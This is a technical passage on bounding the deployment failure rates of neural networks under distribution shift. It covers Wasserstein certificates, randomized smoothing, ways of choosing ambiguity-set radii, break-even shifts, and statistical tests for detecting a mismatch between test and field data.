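In a small example, each picture is described only by its brightness, which is 0.2 for half of the test pictures and 0.6 for the other half. If a new camera records the dark ones at 0.3, the plan with the least total movement moves half of the probability by 0.1, so the distance is 0.05. If the camera records them at 0.9, the distance is 0.35. Total variation is 0.5 in both cases.

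### From single inputs to a distribution

A bound follows from this definition and local robustness results. Suppose the network fails on a share $q$ of test inputs. Call a correctly handled input "proven" if someone has shown that no failure lies closer to it than $r$, and let $\beta$ be the share of inputs that are handled correctly but not proven.

Now move the probability from $P$ to $Q$ by the cheapest plan, at an average distance of at most $\rho$. Even if every failing or unproven input ends up as a failure, they contribute at most $q+\beta$. A proven input has to move at least $r$ to become a failure, and no more than $\rho/r$ of the probability can move that far without pushing the average above $\rho$. The failure probability $z$ in deployment therefore satisfies

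$$z\le q+\beta+\frac{\rho}{r}.$$

With $r=0.5$ and $\rho=0.01$, the last term is 2%. An assessor can bound $q+\beta$ with the Clopper-Pearson method by counting every unproven input as a failure. If 2,995 test inputs all pass and are all proven, $q+\beta$ is at most 0.1% with 95% confidence. The whole bound is then 2.1%, and further testing can't bring it below 2%.

The proof for each input has to cover every change smaller than $r$. The statistical estimates of local robustness described earlier aren't enough, however small the estimated error rate, because the worst-case shift could consist entirely of the rare changes that cause errors.

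Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, apply the same $\rho/r$ term to dynamical systems with unknown equations, and credit the underlying theorem to Campi and colleagues. They learn a region from 1,000 recorded trajectories and count a new trajectory as a failure if it leaves that region. After a slight shift in the starting points and disturbances, 3,000 new trajectories failed less often than the bound allowed. This test may not have been demanding, because the radius $\rho$ was 0.0243, and if $r$ was 0.03, as in the paper's other simulation, the $\rho/r$ term alone was 81%.

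The bound also assumes that the right answer stays the same when an input changes. Kumar and colleagues build this into the distance by making it infinite between two inputs with different right answers. This rules out both concept shift and label shift. Matching the German mix of pets would mean turning cats into dogs or dogs into cats, so that mix is infinitely far from either tester's pictures. An assessor still needs the frequency-based bounds for such changes.

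### Putting a price on movement

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, work with a second form of the same problem, called the dual. Imagine an opponent who may move each test input anywhere but pays a price $\gamma$ for each unit of movement. Let $\ell(x)$ be the loss on input $x$ and $c(x',x)$ the cost of moving $x$ to $x'$. Then

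$$\max_{W_c(P,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb E_Q[\ell]=\min_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma\rho+\mathbb E_P\Big[\max_{x'}\big(\ell(x')-\gamma\,c(x',x)\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

The search over all possible distributions becomes a separate search around each test input. Any penalty weight on moving the inputs gives a valid upper bound, and the smallest such bound equals the worst case if the loss and the transport cost are continuous.

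The basic certificate is nearly a special case of the dual bound. Let the loss be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, let the transport cost be distance, and set the dual multiplier to $1/r$. An input whose nearest failure is at distance $s$ contributes $1-s/r$, or nothing if $s$ is at least $r$. Suppose 0.1% of inputs fail, 1% are 0.2 away from a failure and the rest are at least 0.5 away. With $\rho=0.01$ and $r=0.5$, the basic certificate gives 3.1%. The dual bound gives 2.7%, because it doesn't count the nearby inputs as full failures.

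Finding the best move for each input can be hard. For networks built from ReLUs, a common type of unit with a sharp bend in its response, Sinha and colleagues prove that this search is NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. They avoid the problem by requiring a smooth loss. Let $L$ be a limit on how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the input moves. If the penalty for moving an input is the squared distance times a multiplier of at least $L$, the loss minus the penalty has a single peak, which can be found by following the slope uphill.

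That solution fails for large networks because the penalty $\gamma$ also multiplies the radius $\rho$. Known bounds on $L$ grow very large as a network gets bigger. If the assessor has to set $\gamma$ at 1,000, $\gamma\rho$ reaches 1 at a radius of 0.001, which with squared distances corresponds to moving each input by about 0.03. Because a yes-or-no failure isn't smooth, the method bounds an average loss instead of the failure probability. With the usual cross-entropy loss, every wrong answer has a loss of at least $\ln 2$, so the failure probability is at most the average loss divided by 0.69. For an average loss of 0.05, that upper bound is 7.2%.

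Sinha and colleagues trained a smooth network on MNIST to resist adversarial changes to its inputs. It kept at least 99% accuracy on ordinary digits, and the certificate stayed above the worst losses they found on test digits. However, the plotted certificate omits the allowance for sampling error, and at the chosen penalty for changing inputs, the single-peak condition held for only 98% of the training digits. They concede that the full bounds may be too large for security-critical use. Much of the excess arises because the bounds cover every network that training might have produced. An assessor with one finished network and fresh test inputs needs only an ordinary confidence bound on an average.

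Weber and colleagues compared this certificate with their own Hellinger certificate on artificial data, where a shift moved clusters of points by a fixed amount. Sinha and colleagues' bound quickly became useless as the shift grew, and it loosened as the networks got wider or deeper. The Hellinger bound hardly depended on the network. But it is only useful when the shifted data overlap with the original data, as these bell-shaped clusters did, so it would have been useless for the railway's redder pictures.

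### Random smoothing

Kumar and colleagues need no smoothness constant, because they change the system instead. Before the network classifies an input, the system applies a random change to it, such as a small shift in colour. Two slightly different pictures then become two overlapping clouds of possible pictures, and whatever the network does, its failure rates on the two clouds can differ by no more than their total variation. If that total variation is at most $\psi(d)$ for pictures a distance $d$ apart, and $\psi$ is a concave function (one that never gets steeper), then averaging over the cheapest transport plan gives

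$$|z-q|\le\psi(\rho),$$

where $q$ and $z$ are the failure probabilities of the randomised system in testing and in deployment. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$,

$$\psi(\rho)=\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{\rho}{2\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)\approx\frac{0.4\,\rho}{\sigma}\quad\text{for small }\rho.$$

With $\sigma=0.5$ and $\rho=0.01$, the allowance for the shift is 0.8 percentage points. For uniform noise of width $a$, the allowance is $\rho/a$, so $a$ replaces $r$. The bound requires no proof about individual inputs and does not depend on $\beta$.

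Kumar and colleagues certified a standard ResNet-110 image classifier on CIFAR-10. They measured its accuracy with 100,000 samples, took a Clopper-Pearson bound at 99.9% confidence and subtracted $\psi(\rho)$. The computation took about 25 seconds. In the colour experiment, a shift multiplies the red, green and blue channels by $2^{\theta_R}$, $2^{\theta_G}$ and $2^{\theta_B}$ and then rescales the picture. The distance between two pictures is the length of the vector $\theta$ that turns one into the other, so a camera that records red 10% more strongly moves every picture by 0.14. For that shift, with $\sigma=0.5$, the certified accuracy would be 11 percentage points lower than the measured accuracy.

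A different kind of noise removes that loss. If the system keeps only one randomly chosen colour channel and rescales it, multiplying the channels beforehand makes no difference, so the certified accuracy is 87.1% for colour shifts of any size. Rotating the hues at random gives a similarly constant figure for hue shifts, but for brightness and saturation the certified accuracy falls with distance.

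A certified accuracy of 87.1% allows the network to fail on 12.9% of pictures. More noise makes the allowance for a shift smaller but usually makes the network less accurate even without a shift. For a target failure rate of 0.1%, Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ would allow a radius of at most 0.00125, even if the randomised network never failed in testing. The railway would also have to run the randomised version, so test results from the original network would not apply.

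The same theorem applies to deliberate attacks. An attacker whose changes are limited only on average across images can leave robust images alone and concentrate all the changes on fragile ones. Certificates with a fixed limit for each image do not cover this strategy. On CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy under such attacks was well above the measured accuracy of an undefended network.

*Robustness of Diffusion Models under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses noise in a related way to study diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. It describes deployment shifts with a Wasserstein radius. Adding Gaussian noise gives every distribution a positive density everywhere, so researchers can compare distributions that originally had no images in common.

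### Populations of sites

Najafi and colleagues, whose frequency-based certificates treat hospitals or other sites as draws from a population, also consider new sites whose data are unlike any in the test. In this case, a central server sends each site $k$ the model and a radius $\rho_k$, and the site returns the worst average loss within that radius of its own data. The server then looks for the way to divide a total allowance among the sites that produces the highest average loss.

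How the allowance is divided matters because some sites are more fragile than others. Suppose there are 100 hospitals and the average radius is 0.01. At 90 of them, every test input is at least 0.5 away from a failure, but at the other ten, every input is 0.1 away. Spreading the allowance evenly gives an average failure probability of 2.8%. Giving it all to the ten fragile hospitals allows every input there to move by 0.1, which is enough to make it fail, and the average rises to 10%.

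The result bounds the average loss across sites but not the share of sites whose loss exceeds a given limit, which a regulator licensing each hospital would want to know. Najafi and colleagues applied the method to that share anyway, in experiments with 1,000 simulated sites on each of four image collections, and the bounds held. The simulated sites differed in their mix of classes and in random linear changes to the images, so the differences between them were much milder than those between real hospitals.

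Najafi and colleagues also omit two conditions needed to make the calculation at each site easy to solve. They call it convex whenever the transport cost is convex, citing Sinha and colleagues, whose result also requires a smooth loss and a large enough transport penalty. Without these conditions, a site may miss its worst case and report too low a loss, in which case the server's figure would no longer be an upper bound.

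### Which real changes are small?

Hardly any realistic input changes are small in pixel distance, usually measured as Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between two pictures' numbers. Raising each of a CIFAR-10 picture's 3,072 numbers by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves the picture by 0.55, though nobody would see the difference. If a new camera does this to every picture, $\rho/r$ is 1.1 for $r=0.5$, which is above 1, so the bound gives no information. If every number changes by the same amount, the radius of 0.01 in the earlier calculation allows a change of less than a twentieth of one brightness level on an ordinary 256-level scale.

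Weather is worse for the bound. Fog that changes each pixel value by 0.2 moves an image a distance of 11, so the bound becomes useless once 5% of previously clear scenes are foggy.

A rare fault can also register as a large shift. According to Sinha and colleagues' figures, an MNIST digit is on average 9.2 away from a completely black image. If a loose cable turns 1% of digits black, the Wasserstein distance is 0.092, and with $r=0.5$ the certificate adds 18 percentage points to the failure probability, although the fault can add at most one. The assessor can avoid this overestimate by counting the 1% as certain failures, as total variation does, and using transport only for small changes to the rest.

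Kumar and colleagues measure distance between colours by the settings of a transformation, which makes some large pixel changes small. But their distance is infinite between any two pictures that aren't exact recolourings of each other. If the railway's new camera also adds a trace of sensor noise, the shift falls outside every radius, the same problem f-divergences had. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed distances may not suit more complicated changes, and leave weather patterns, facial expressions and users' preferences to future work. These distances suit the arrival of new users particularly poorly, because new users mostly bring different demands rather than slightly altered versions of the old ones.

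These certificates currently suit a narrow range of sensor changes that an engineer can write as a formula. For other changes, pictures taken with the new camera would be far more informative.

### Learned distances

Counting some directions of change more heavily than others can widen that range. *Distributionally Robust Control with End-to-End Statistically Guaranteed Metric Learning* (2025) replaces the ordinary length of a change, $\|x'-x\|$, with $\|\Lambda(x'-x)\|$, where the matrix $\Lambda$ stretches or shrinks each direction. The method learns $\Lambda$ from how well the resulting controller performs.

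Rescaling the distance can greatly reduce the transport term. Suppose a network tolerates changes in brightness of up to 1 but changes in blur of only up to 0.1, and a new camera changes the brightness of every picture by 0.1 and leaves blur alone. With ordinary distance, $r$ is 0.1 and the transport term is 100%. If blur counts ten times as much, and the network tolerates every combined change of length less than 1 on the new scale, $r$ is 1 and the term is 10%. However, a matrix chosen for good performance may not describe the changes that actually occur. An assessor should settle on the matrix before seeing the test results, because otherwise a developer could keep adjusting the distance until the certificate looked good.

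Another approach measures distance between the codes that a trained encoder produces from images. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness (almost) without Touching the Pre-Trained Foundation* (2025) compares the codes of a set of inputs before and after a change. The Wasserstein distance between the two sets of codes is never more than the average distance between matching codes, because pairing each code with its own altered version is one of the transport plans that the Wasserstein distance minimises over. The set-level distance can therefore understate how far individual inputs moved. An assessor who photographs the same scenes with both cameras can use the average distance between matching codes as a cautious estimate of the certificate's radius.

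*A Theoretical Framework for OOD Robustness in Transformers using Gevrey Classes* (2025) considers a bigger difference between training and test data, in which the two share no underlying meanings. It derives upper bounds on the mean squared error of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Those bounds start from the training distribution, and an assessor would still have to convert the squared error into a failure probability.

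Measuring distance between codes could place photographs of the same street in sun and in fog close together, but the proof of local robustness then has to use the same distance. It must cover every image whose code lies within $r$ of the tested image's code, including images that the encoder can't tell apart. In the earlier example, a foggy scene has the same code as an ordinary grey one. If a network fails only in the fog, the grey scene is at distance zero from a failure, so the network isn't locally robust there for any positive $r$.

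## How large the ambiguity set should be

A worst-case certificate requires the test and deployment distributions to differ by no more than the ambiguity set's radius. Someone has to justify that radius, and Cauchois and colleagues describe choosing it as a longstanding problem.

Much of the advice on choosing a radius deals with sampling error, the gap between a sample and its own population. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), a review of the field, notes that an ambiguity set can serve as a confidence set for the true distribution, in which case the radius can shrink as the sample grows. But testing more German scenes does not reduce the gap between a railway in Germany and one in Norway. Even for sampling error, *Residuals-based distributionally robust optimization with covariate information* (2020) warns that radii from theory involve unknown constants and are typically too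 cautious in practice.

### Ranges set by judgement

Engineers usually know more about named conditions than about distances between distributions. Suppose 10% of the test scenes are at night, an operator's timetable limits night running to 20%, and nothing else changes. The density ratio is then at most 2, so a failure probability of 0.001 in testing becomes at most 0.002 in operation. Converting the 20% limit into a total variation or chi-squared radius would give a much higher worst case, as in the earlier example of night scenes. The assessor should therefore limit the density ratio or use Bishop and Povyakalo's class formula.

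*Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) similarly relies on the analyst's judgement to decide where to run trials. The analyst specifies the directions in which future sites may differ from the candidate sites, such as poorer, more rural or larger, and by how many standard deviations.

*Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2025) bases the penalty for moving each numerical input on two judgements by the analyst, how far the input might move ($u$) and the probability that it will stay within that range ($c$). The penalty per unit of movement is $-\ln(1-c)/u$. At 95% certainty, it is about 30 for an input that might move by 0.1 and about 6 for one that might move by 0.5, so the ambiguity set allows more movement where the analyst expects it. The formula assumes that changes follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at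 zero. The analyst must still tune the overall radius separately.

An assessor can only give ranges for conditions they have thought of. As with learned distances, they should fix the ranges before seeing any test results, preferably from records, for example by using the darkest month in ten years of timetables.

### Distances estimated from past shifts

A supplier with many sites could measure how far each one is from the test distribution and assume that the next will be no further away than the furthest of them. If the sites are like random draws from one population, the probability that the next site is further away than all $K$ earlier ones is at most $1/(K+1)$. The supplier therefore needs at least 19 earlier sites for 95% confidence.

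The distances are hard to measure. Two samples of photographs have practically no picture in common, even if they come from the same camera, so applying the Hellinger formula directly to the samples gives a distance of 1, the maximum. The assessor would first have to estimate both densities, which takes an impractical number of pictures when the data have many dimensions. Measurement is easier if only the mix of classes changes. Weber and colleagues show that the Hellinger distance then depends only on the two lists of class frequencies, which are easy to estimate.

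The Wasserstein distance between two samples is more informative, but its error shrinks only at about $n^{-1/d}$ for samples of size $n$ in $d$ dimensions. If each picture is encoded as sixteen numbers, halving the error takes about 65,000 times as many pictures. With too few pictures, two samples from the same distribution can look far apart. A comparison of only a few features, such as brightness and contrast, is easy to calculate but can miss most of the shift.

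An ambiguity set whose radius is learned from data can still miss the true distribution more often than intended. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) used a neural network to predict the distribution for each new task, and a conformal method to choose a radius so that the set should contain the true distribution 95% of the time. Over 4,000 tasks, many of them deliberately unlike the earlier ones, the sets contained it about 70% of the time by the paper's numerical approximation. A simpler method that ignored each task's features reached 89%. In the hardest of four conditions, the rates were 19% and 69%, respectively. The paper also warns that a smaller radius doesn't show greater reliability.

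Cauchois and colleagues choose the radius without measuring distances between inputs. They argue that future data could shift at least as much as the data already vary within the validation set. Their method picks random directions in the input space and finds the slice of data along each one where the prediction sets have the lowest coverage. It then raises the radius until coverage is adequate in the worst slices for most directions. They call the method well motivated but "still heuristic".

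The same idea can give a radius for a failure probability. Suppose a network fails on 0.1% of all test scenes and 0.5% of the darkest tenth. A chi-squared radius of 0.016 is enough for the certificate to cover a system that meets only those dark scenes, but the chi-squared distance between the dark scenes and the whole test set is 9. The radius of 0.016 reflects how much darkness raises this network's failure rate, so an assessor can't present it as a limit on how far use will differ from the tests. Another shift at a distance of 9 could raise the failure rate far more.

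*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) also chooses the radius empirically, selecting one for which the certificate holds on a target share of validation batches. If none of the radii tried is large enough, it keeps doubling the largest. These methods need failures to calibrate the radius. If 3,000 tests all pass, the 300 run in the darkest conditions show only that the failure probability in the dark is below about 1%.

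### The shift that would break the claim

Instead of defending a radius, an assessor can report the smallest shift that would make the claim false. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, call this the stability of a system. If $R$ is the cost of an error and $y$ the highest average cost that the user will accept, stability is

$$I_y(P)=\inf_Q\{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P):\ \mathbb E_Q[R]\ge y\}.$$

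They argue that engineers find it easier to say how much loss is tolerable than to choose a distance. They compare this approach to the argument that smoking causes lung cancer, which was credible because an unrecorded cause would have had to be unrealistically strong to explain the link.

For yes-or-no failures, the two-coin formula gives the break-even radius directly. The table uses a permitted failure probability of 0.01. Night scenes make up 1% of the tests, and the last column shows how far that share could rise before the shift reached the break-even radius for a network tested to a failure probability of 0.001.

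| Distance | Tested to 0.001 | Tested to 0.0001 | Night scenes, from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.009 | 0.0099 | 1.9% |
| Density ratio | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Chi-squared | 0.081 | 0.98 | 3.8% |
| Kullback-Leibler | 0.014 | 0.036 | 3.1% |
| Hellinger | 0.048 | 0.064 | 2.8% |

If the 0.001 is a 95% confidence bound, the break-even radius holds with the same confidence, because a better network would tolerate a larger shift. Ten times as much testing hardly changes the break-even total variation distance but raises the break-even density ratio tenfold. A developer could therefore choose whichever distance makes the claim seem more robust, so the assessor should name the distance in advance or report several.

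Within a chi-squared radius $\rho$, the average of any measured quantity can differ from its test average by at most $\sqrt\rho$ times its standard deviation in the tests. At the break-even radius of 0.081, this limit is 0.28 standard deviations. If scenes in use are on average 0.3 standard deviations darker than the test scenes, the shift exceeds the break-even radius. The certificate then no longer guarantees safety, though the network may still be safe.

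Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, express the same idea on a scale from 0 to 1. They take the smallest Kullback-Leibler distance $D$ that would overturn a statistical finding, such as a positive effect of a treatment, and report $e^{-D}$. A value near 1 means that a tiny shift would overturn the finding. They suggest treating anything above 0.6 as a warning, but acknowledge that the threshold should depend on the expected shift. The claim in the table scores 0.986. For a network tested to a failure probability of 0.001, the score would fall to 0.6 only if users accepted a failure probability of 0.13, so the threshold doesn't help with rare failures.

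They also calculate scores for shifts in one variable alone. In one example, the general score is 0.465 but the score for a single variable is 0, because no change in that variable's distribution could overturn the finding. An assessor who divides demands into classes can do something similar. In Bishop and Povyakalo's example of 3,000 clean tests, the bound stays below 1% until class 3 exceeds 2% of demands or class 1 exceeds 78%. Operators can compare those percentages with a log much more easily than they can compare a chi-squared distance of 0.081 with one.

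For yes-or-no failures, the break-even radius depends only on the tested failure rate and the permitted one, so it can't distinguish two networks with the same tested failure rate. Namkoong and colleagues trained two models on 2015 data to predict who uses healthcare. The models were almost equally accurate on fresh 2015 data, but their accuracy diverged sharply in later years. The researchers' measure distinguishes such models by using the expected error for each combination of selected variables, which shows whether errors concentrate in groups that might grow.

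A Kullback-Leibler distance can't measure a shift to inputs that the tests could never produce. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (2024) therefore sets one penalty for changing the inputs and another for changing their frequencies, then finds the combination with the smallest total penalty that raises the average loss to the limit. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) considers stability measures more intuitive than worst cases over a set of fixed size. With stability measures, the user must still judge whether a shift of the reported size is likely.

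### How far performance has fallen

Measured drops in accuracy give some idea of what is likely. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original procedures. Cauchois and colleagues report that accuracy fell from published levels by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by more than 11 on ImageNet, and that error rates rose by 50% to 100%.

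The total variation distance between two distributions is at least as large as the change in a network's failure probability between them. If a shift explains the whole fall in accuracy, the new ImageNet pictures are at least 0.11 from the old ones, twelve times the break-even radius of 0.009, even though they were collected in a careful attempt to reproduce the same distribution. The density ratio suggests a less serious problem, because doubling the error rate requires a ratio of only 2, well below the break-even value of 10. Which comparison matters depends on whether such a shift would double the failure rate of a network that fails once in 1,000 tests or raise it by several percentage points. Results from networks that fail on a tenth or more of their inputs can't show which would happen.

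The 2021 benchmark WILDS collects datasets with shifts that arise in real use. One of them, iWildCam, contains camera-trap photographs of animals. The test photographs come from different camera positions and times, so the lighting, the vegetation and the mix of animals all change. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses an ambiguity set that allows a small change to every picture and any change to a small share of them. With suitable settings, its prediction sets contained the right animal 90% of the time and listed about seven of the 182 classes. But those settings came from a plot of coverage on the shifted photographs, and the paper leaves estimating them to future work.

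Also in 2021, outside researchers checked a sepsis model from Epic, a hospital software supplier, that hundreds of American hospitals were using. Namkoong and colleagues quote the finding that it performed "substantially worse" than Epic claimed. The comparison alone doesn't show how much of the gap came from a change in patients and how much from a difference in how Epic measured success.

The performance of newer networks may drop less when the data shift. In Li and colleagues' satellite-image experiment, described earlier, the network built on CLIP lost about four percentage points between the two periods, while the others lost seven to nine. This suggests that broader training can reduce the drop, but four networks on one dataset are too few to show that drops have shrunk in general. The methods from 2025 and 2026 described here don't settle this either, because their tests use simulated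 shifts or, for iWildCam, an older benchmark.

### Certified and observed falls

When researchers compared a certified worst case with an observed result, the certified figure was usually worse. In the experiments described earlier, the gap was clear for Weber and colleagues' random class mixes but small for their recoloured digits and for Subbaswamy and colleagues' second hospital. Najafi and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 pictures among simulated sites with different mixes of resolutions or colours. Their certificates stayed above, but fairly close to, the observed share of sites with high losses. In all these experiments, the researchers either created the shift or used information from the new site to set its size. The results support the mathematics of the certificates, but they don't show that anyone can choose the radius in advance.

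*Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) provides evidence against both assuming no shift and guarding against the worst case. The researchers used 680 studies from two projects in which 65 sites repeated social-science experiments, and predicted the result at each site from the result at another. Intervals calculated by assuming no shift contained the actual result too rarely. Adjusting for participants' age, education and other recorded traits didn't fix this, and sometimes made it worse. Worst-case intervals contained the result often enough but were too wide, even though the researchers set the ambiguity set's radius using data that a real user wouldn't have.

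Jin and colleagues instead estimate the unobserved part of a shift from the observed part. They measured how far the average of each recorded trait moved between sites, in standard deviations, and combined these movements into one number. It was usually larger than the remaining shift in the results, measured in the same units. Using it as a limit on that remaining shift gave reliable intervals, much shorter than the worst-case ones. They attribute the pattern to many small, random differences between sites, none chosen to do harm.

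For a network tested to a failure probability of 0.001, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations in the visible traits would allow that probability to rise by 0.3 percentage points more than those traits explain. But these sites were all trying to run the same experiment, and Jin and colleagues warn that the pattern may not hold if, say, one study recruits students and the next recruits middle-aged people. A launch in a new country is closer to that case. Rare failures may also concentrate in the one condition that changed.

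The objection that worst cases are too pessimistic is strongest for ambiguity sets that let a small share of inputs change arbitrarily. *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics* (2024) points out that such sets include distributions that put extra probability on any single point. For example, a total variation radius of 0.009 allows a distribution in which nearly one input in a hundred is the same misclassified image. No operator expects that, but a radius of zero is no more realistic given the ImageNet result.

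Setting the radius too large also has different consequences from setting it too small. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) studies this for decisions such as how much stock to hold. A radius slightly above the true shift worked well, but a much larger one made decisions needlessly cautious. Planners who underestimated the shift badly enough could do better with robust satisficing, which, according to *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (2024), doesn't require choosing a radius. The guarantee from robust satisficing weakens in proportion to the size of the shift. An assessor can also avoid choosing a single radius by publishing the worst case as a curve over many radii.

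Combining limits can keep the worst case from being too pessimistic to use. Suppose the assessor is willing to defend two limits for a network tested to a failure probability of 0.001: no familiar kind of input will become more than twice as common, and at most 0.5% of inputs will be of kinds absent from the tests. If every new kind of input causes a failure, the worst case is $0.995\times0.002+0.005$, or about 0.7%, which meets the 1% limit. Most of that figure comes from the allowance for new inputs, so evidence about how often they occur would strengthen the claim more than further testing would.

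## Checking that tests and use agree, before and after deployment

An assessor can check a declared profile or radius against field data, a random sample of the inputs a system receives in use, instead of relying on judgement alone. The checks range from counting demand classes to training a second network to look for differences. All of them are better at detecting a mismatch than at ruling one out, which is a problem because a bound on the failure probability depends on ruling one out.

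### Counting demand classes

The simplest check requires only the demand class of each field input. Let $O_c$ be the number of field inputs in class $c$, and $E_c$ the number expected under the declared profile. The chi-squared statistic is

$$X^2=\sum_c\frac{(O_c-E_c)^2}{E_c}.$$

The assessor rejects the profile if $X^2$ is above a critical value, which is 9.49 for five classes and a 5% risk of a false alarm. For a continuous quantity such as temperature, Strigini and Littlewood prefer Kolmogorov's test, which uses the largest gap between the observed and declared cumulative distributions.

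They recommend both statistical tests for checking that a test generator works as intended. Testers can apply them to anything measurable, such as the pointing errors of a simulated spacecraft. But a good fit between the generated test cases and the declared profile is not evidence that the profile matches real use. Only field data can provide that evidence.

Even with field data, the chi-squared test can miss changes that matter. In Bishop and Povyakalo's five-class example, the profile predicts two class 3 demands in a field sample of 1,000. Suppose six occur, with four fewer than expected in class 5. $X^2$ is then 8.0, so the assessor keeps the profile. If class 3 really has tripled, however, the bound on the failure probability has tripled too, from 0.001 to 0.003. Testing class 3 separately doesn't settle the matter. Six or more demands would occur by chance 1.7% of the time, but an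 assessor who tests five classes separately has to use a 1% threshold for each to keep the overall risk at 5%. (The critical value is also unreliable for a class with an expected count as low as two.)

Changes inside a class remain undetected, and the bound does not account for them either. Wiesbrock suggests deriving a second profile from the labels of existing data and comparing it with the declared profile, which can reveal unstated assumptions.

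### Comparing samples of pictures

Two-sample tests can detect differences that no class describes. The assessor collects test pictures and unlabelled field pictures and reduces each to a list of features, such as the probabilities the network assigns to each label. One option is to compare the features one at a time with the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. With $K$ features, the assessor raises the alarm only if at least one p-value is below $0.05/K$.

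The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares all the features together. Let $k(x,y)$ be a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for very different ones. For test pictures $x,x'$ and field pictures $y,y'$,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb E[k(x,x')]+\mathbb E[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb E[k(x,y)].$$

If the two distributions are the same, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. To decide whether an estimate is too large to be chance, the assessor repeatedly shuffles the pictures between the two samples and recalculates the estimate. If the original estimate is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the assessor treats the distributions as different.

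Rare conditions are hard to detect with MMD. If a share $\varepsilon$ of field pictures comes from a new condition, $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, while the random error in the estimate is proportional to $1/n$ for samples of size $n$. A condition ten times rarer therefore takes about a hundred times as many pictures to detect.

Both tests also miss anything the features leave out, such as fog that an encoder represents the same way as an ordinary grey sky. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, concede that such cases are trivial to construct but speculate that they are very unlikely unless someone causes them deliberately.

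### Training a classifier to tell test from field

The assessor can also train a domain classifier, a network that predicts whether a picture came from the test or the field. The assessor trains it on half of each sample and measures its accuracy on the other half. If the samples are equally large and come from the same distribution, the classifier should be right about half the time, and a binomial test shows whether it does significantly better. The pictures it most confidently assigns to the field suggest what has changed.

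The classifier's accuracy also gives a lower bound on the distance between the test and field distributions. If its true accuracy is $a$, the total variation distance is at least $2a-1$, so 60% accuracy means a distance of at least 0.2. The assessor can use this bound to show that a certificate's radius is too small, but not that it is large enough, because a better classifier might find a larger difference.

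A shift can be large enough to matter and still be nearly impossible to detect from a domain classifier's accuracy. For a network tested to a failure probability of 0.001, with 0.01 permitted, the break-even total variation was 0.009. At that distance, the best possible domain classifier would be right 50.45% of the time, and the assessor would need about 76,000 held-out pictures for an 80% chance of noticing the shift. If the shift consisted entirely of one new condition, making up 0.9% of use, an assessor who knew what to look for would have a 95% chance of seeing it in about 330 field pictures.

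### The 2018 comparison and later work

Rabanser and colleagues compared these methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They created shifts by adding noise, rotating and zooming images, making adversarial changes, or removing some or all of one class. The table shows how often four of the methods detected a shift.

| Method | 100 pictures | 1,000 pictures | 10,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tests on the network's label probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
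| MMD on codes from an untrained autoencoder | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Chi-squared test on predicted labels | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Domain classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best method was also the most convenient, because it uses outputs the network already produces. But when a shift affected only 10% of the pictures, the method detected 25% of shifts with 100 pictures and 66% with 10,000.

Some of the detected differences were harmless. The sixes in MNIST's training set lean slightly further to the right than those in its test set, and a statistical test on the raw pixels gave a p-value of $2.7\times10^{-10}$. In another dataset, photographs of objects taken from two ranges of angles were clearly different, but the classifier did equally well on both.

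Later work hasn't established a new best method. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) repeated the experiments with three tests, including MMD, and found that adversarial changes affecting few pictures were the hardest to detect. Weak noise and missing classes were harder for Rabanser and colleagues' best method, so which changes are hardest to detect seems to depend on the test. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares whole monitoring tools, partly because software libraries may implement the same statistical test differently. It uses features from networks pretrained on ImageNet.

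The more important change is that some researchers now try to detect failures rather than just any shift in the data. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) argues that much of the research on shift detection doesn't look for shifts that significantly change performance. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) targets failures, as its title indicates. This is closer to what an assessor needs, since investigating an alarm about a harmless shift wastes effort.

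### What an equivalence test requires

An assessor may find no significant difference between test and operational data only because there is too little data. With 100 images, Rabanser and colleagues' best method missed more than half of the shifts they had created. An ordinary significance test takes a match as the default and rejects it only on strong evidence, so a small sample favours the developer.

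An equivalence test assumes that the mismatch between tests and use is at least as large as a stated margin, and requires strong evidence to reject that assumption. The assessor must set the margin in advance, and the margin should limit a quantity that affects the failure probability.

Suppose the assessor wants to show that class 3, with 0.2% of the tests, makes up less than 0.4% of use, so that it can at most double the bound. The 95% Clopper-Pearson upper limit on its share of use must then be below 0.4%. In a sample of 3,000 field demands, that means at most six can be from class 3. Even if the true share is exactly 0.2%, the profile has only a 61% chance of passing, and raising that chance to 90% requires about 6,700 demands. Checking all five classes requires more demands, because each limit then needs higher confidence.

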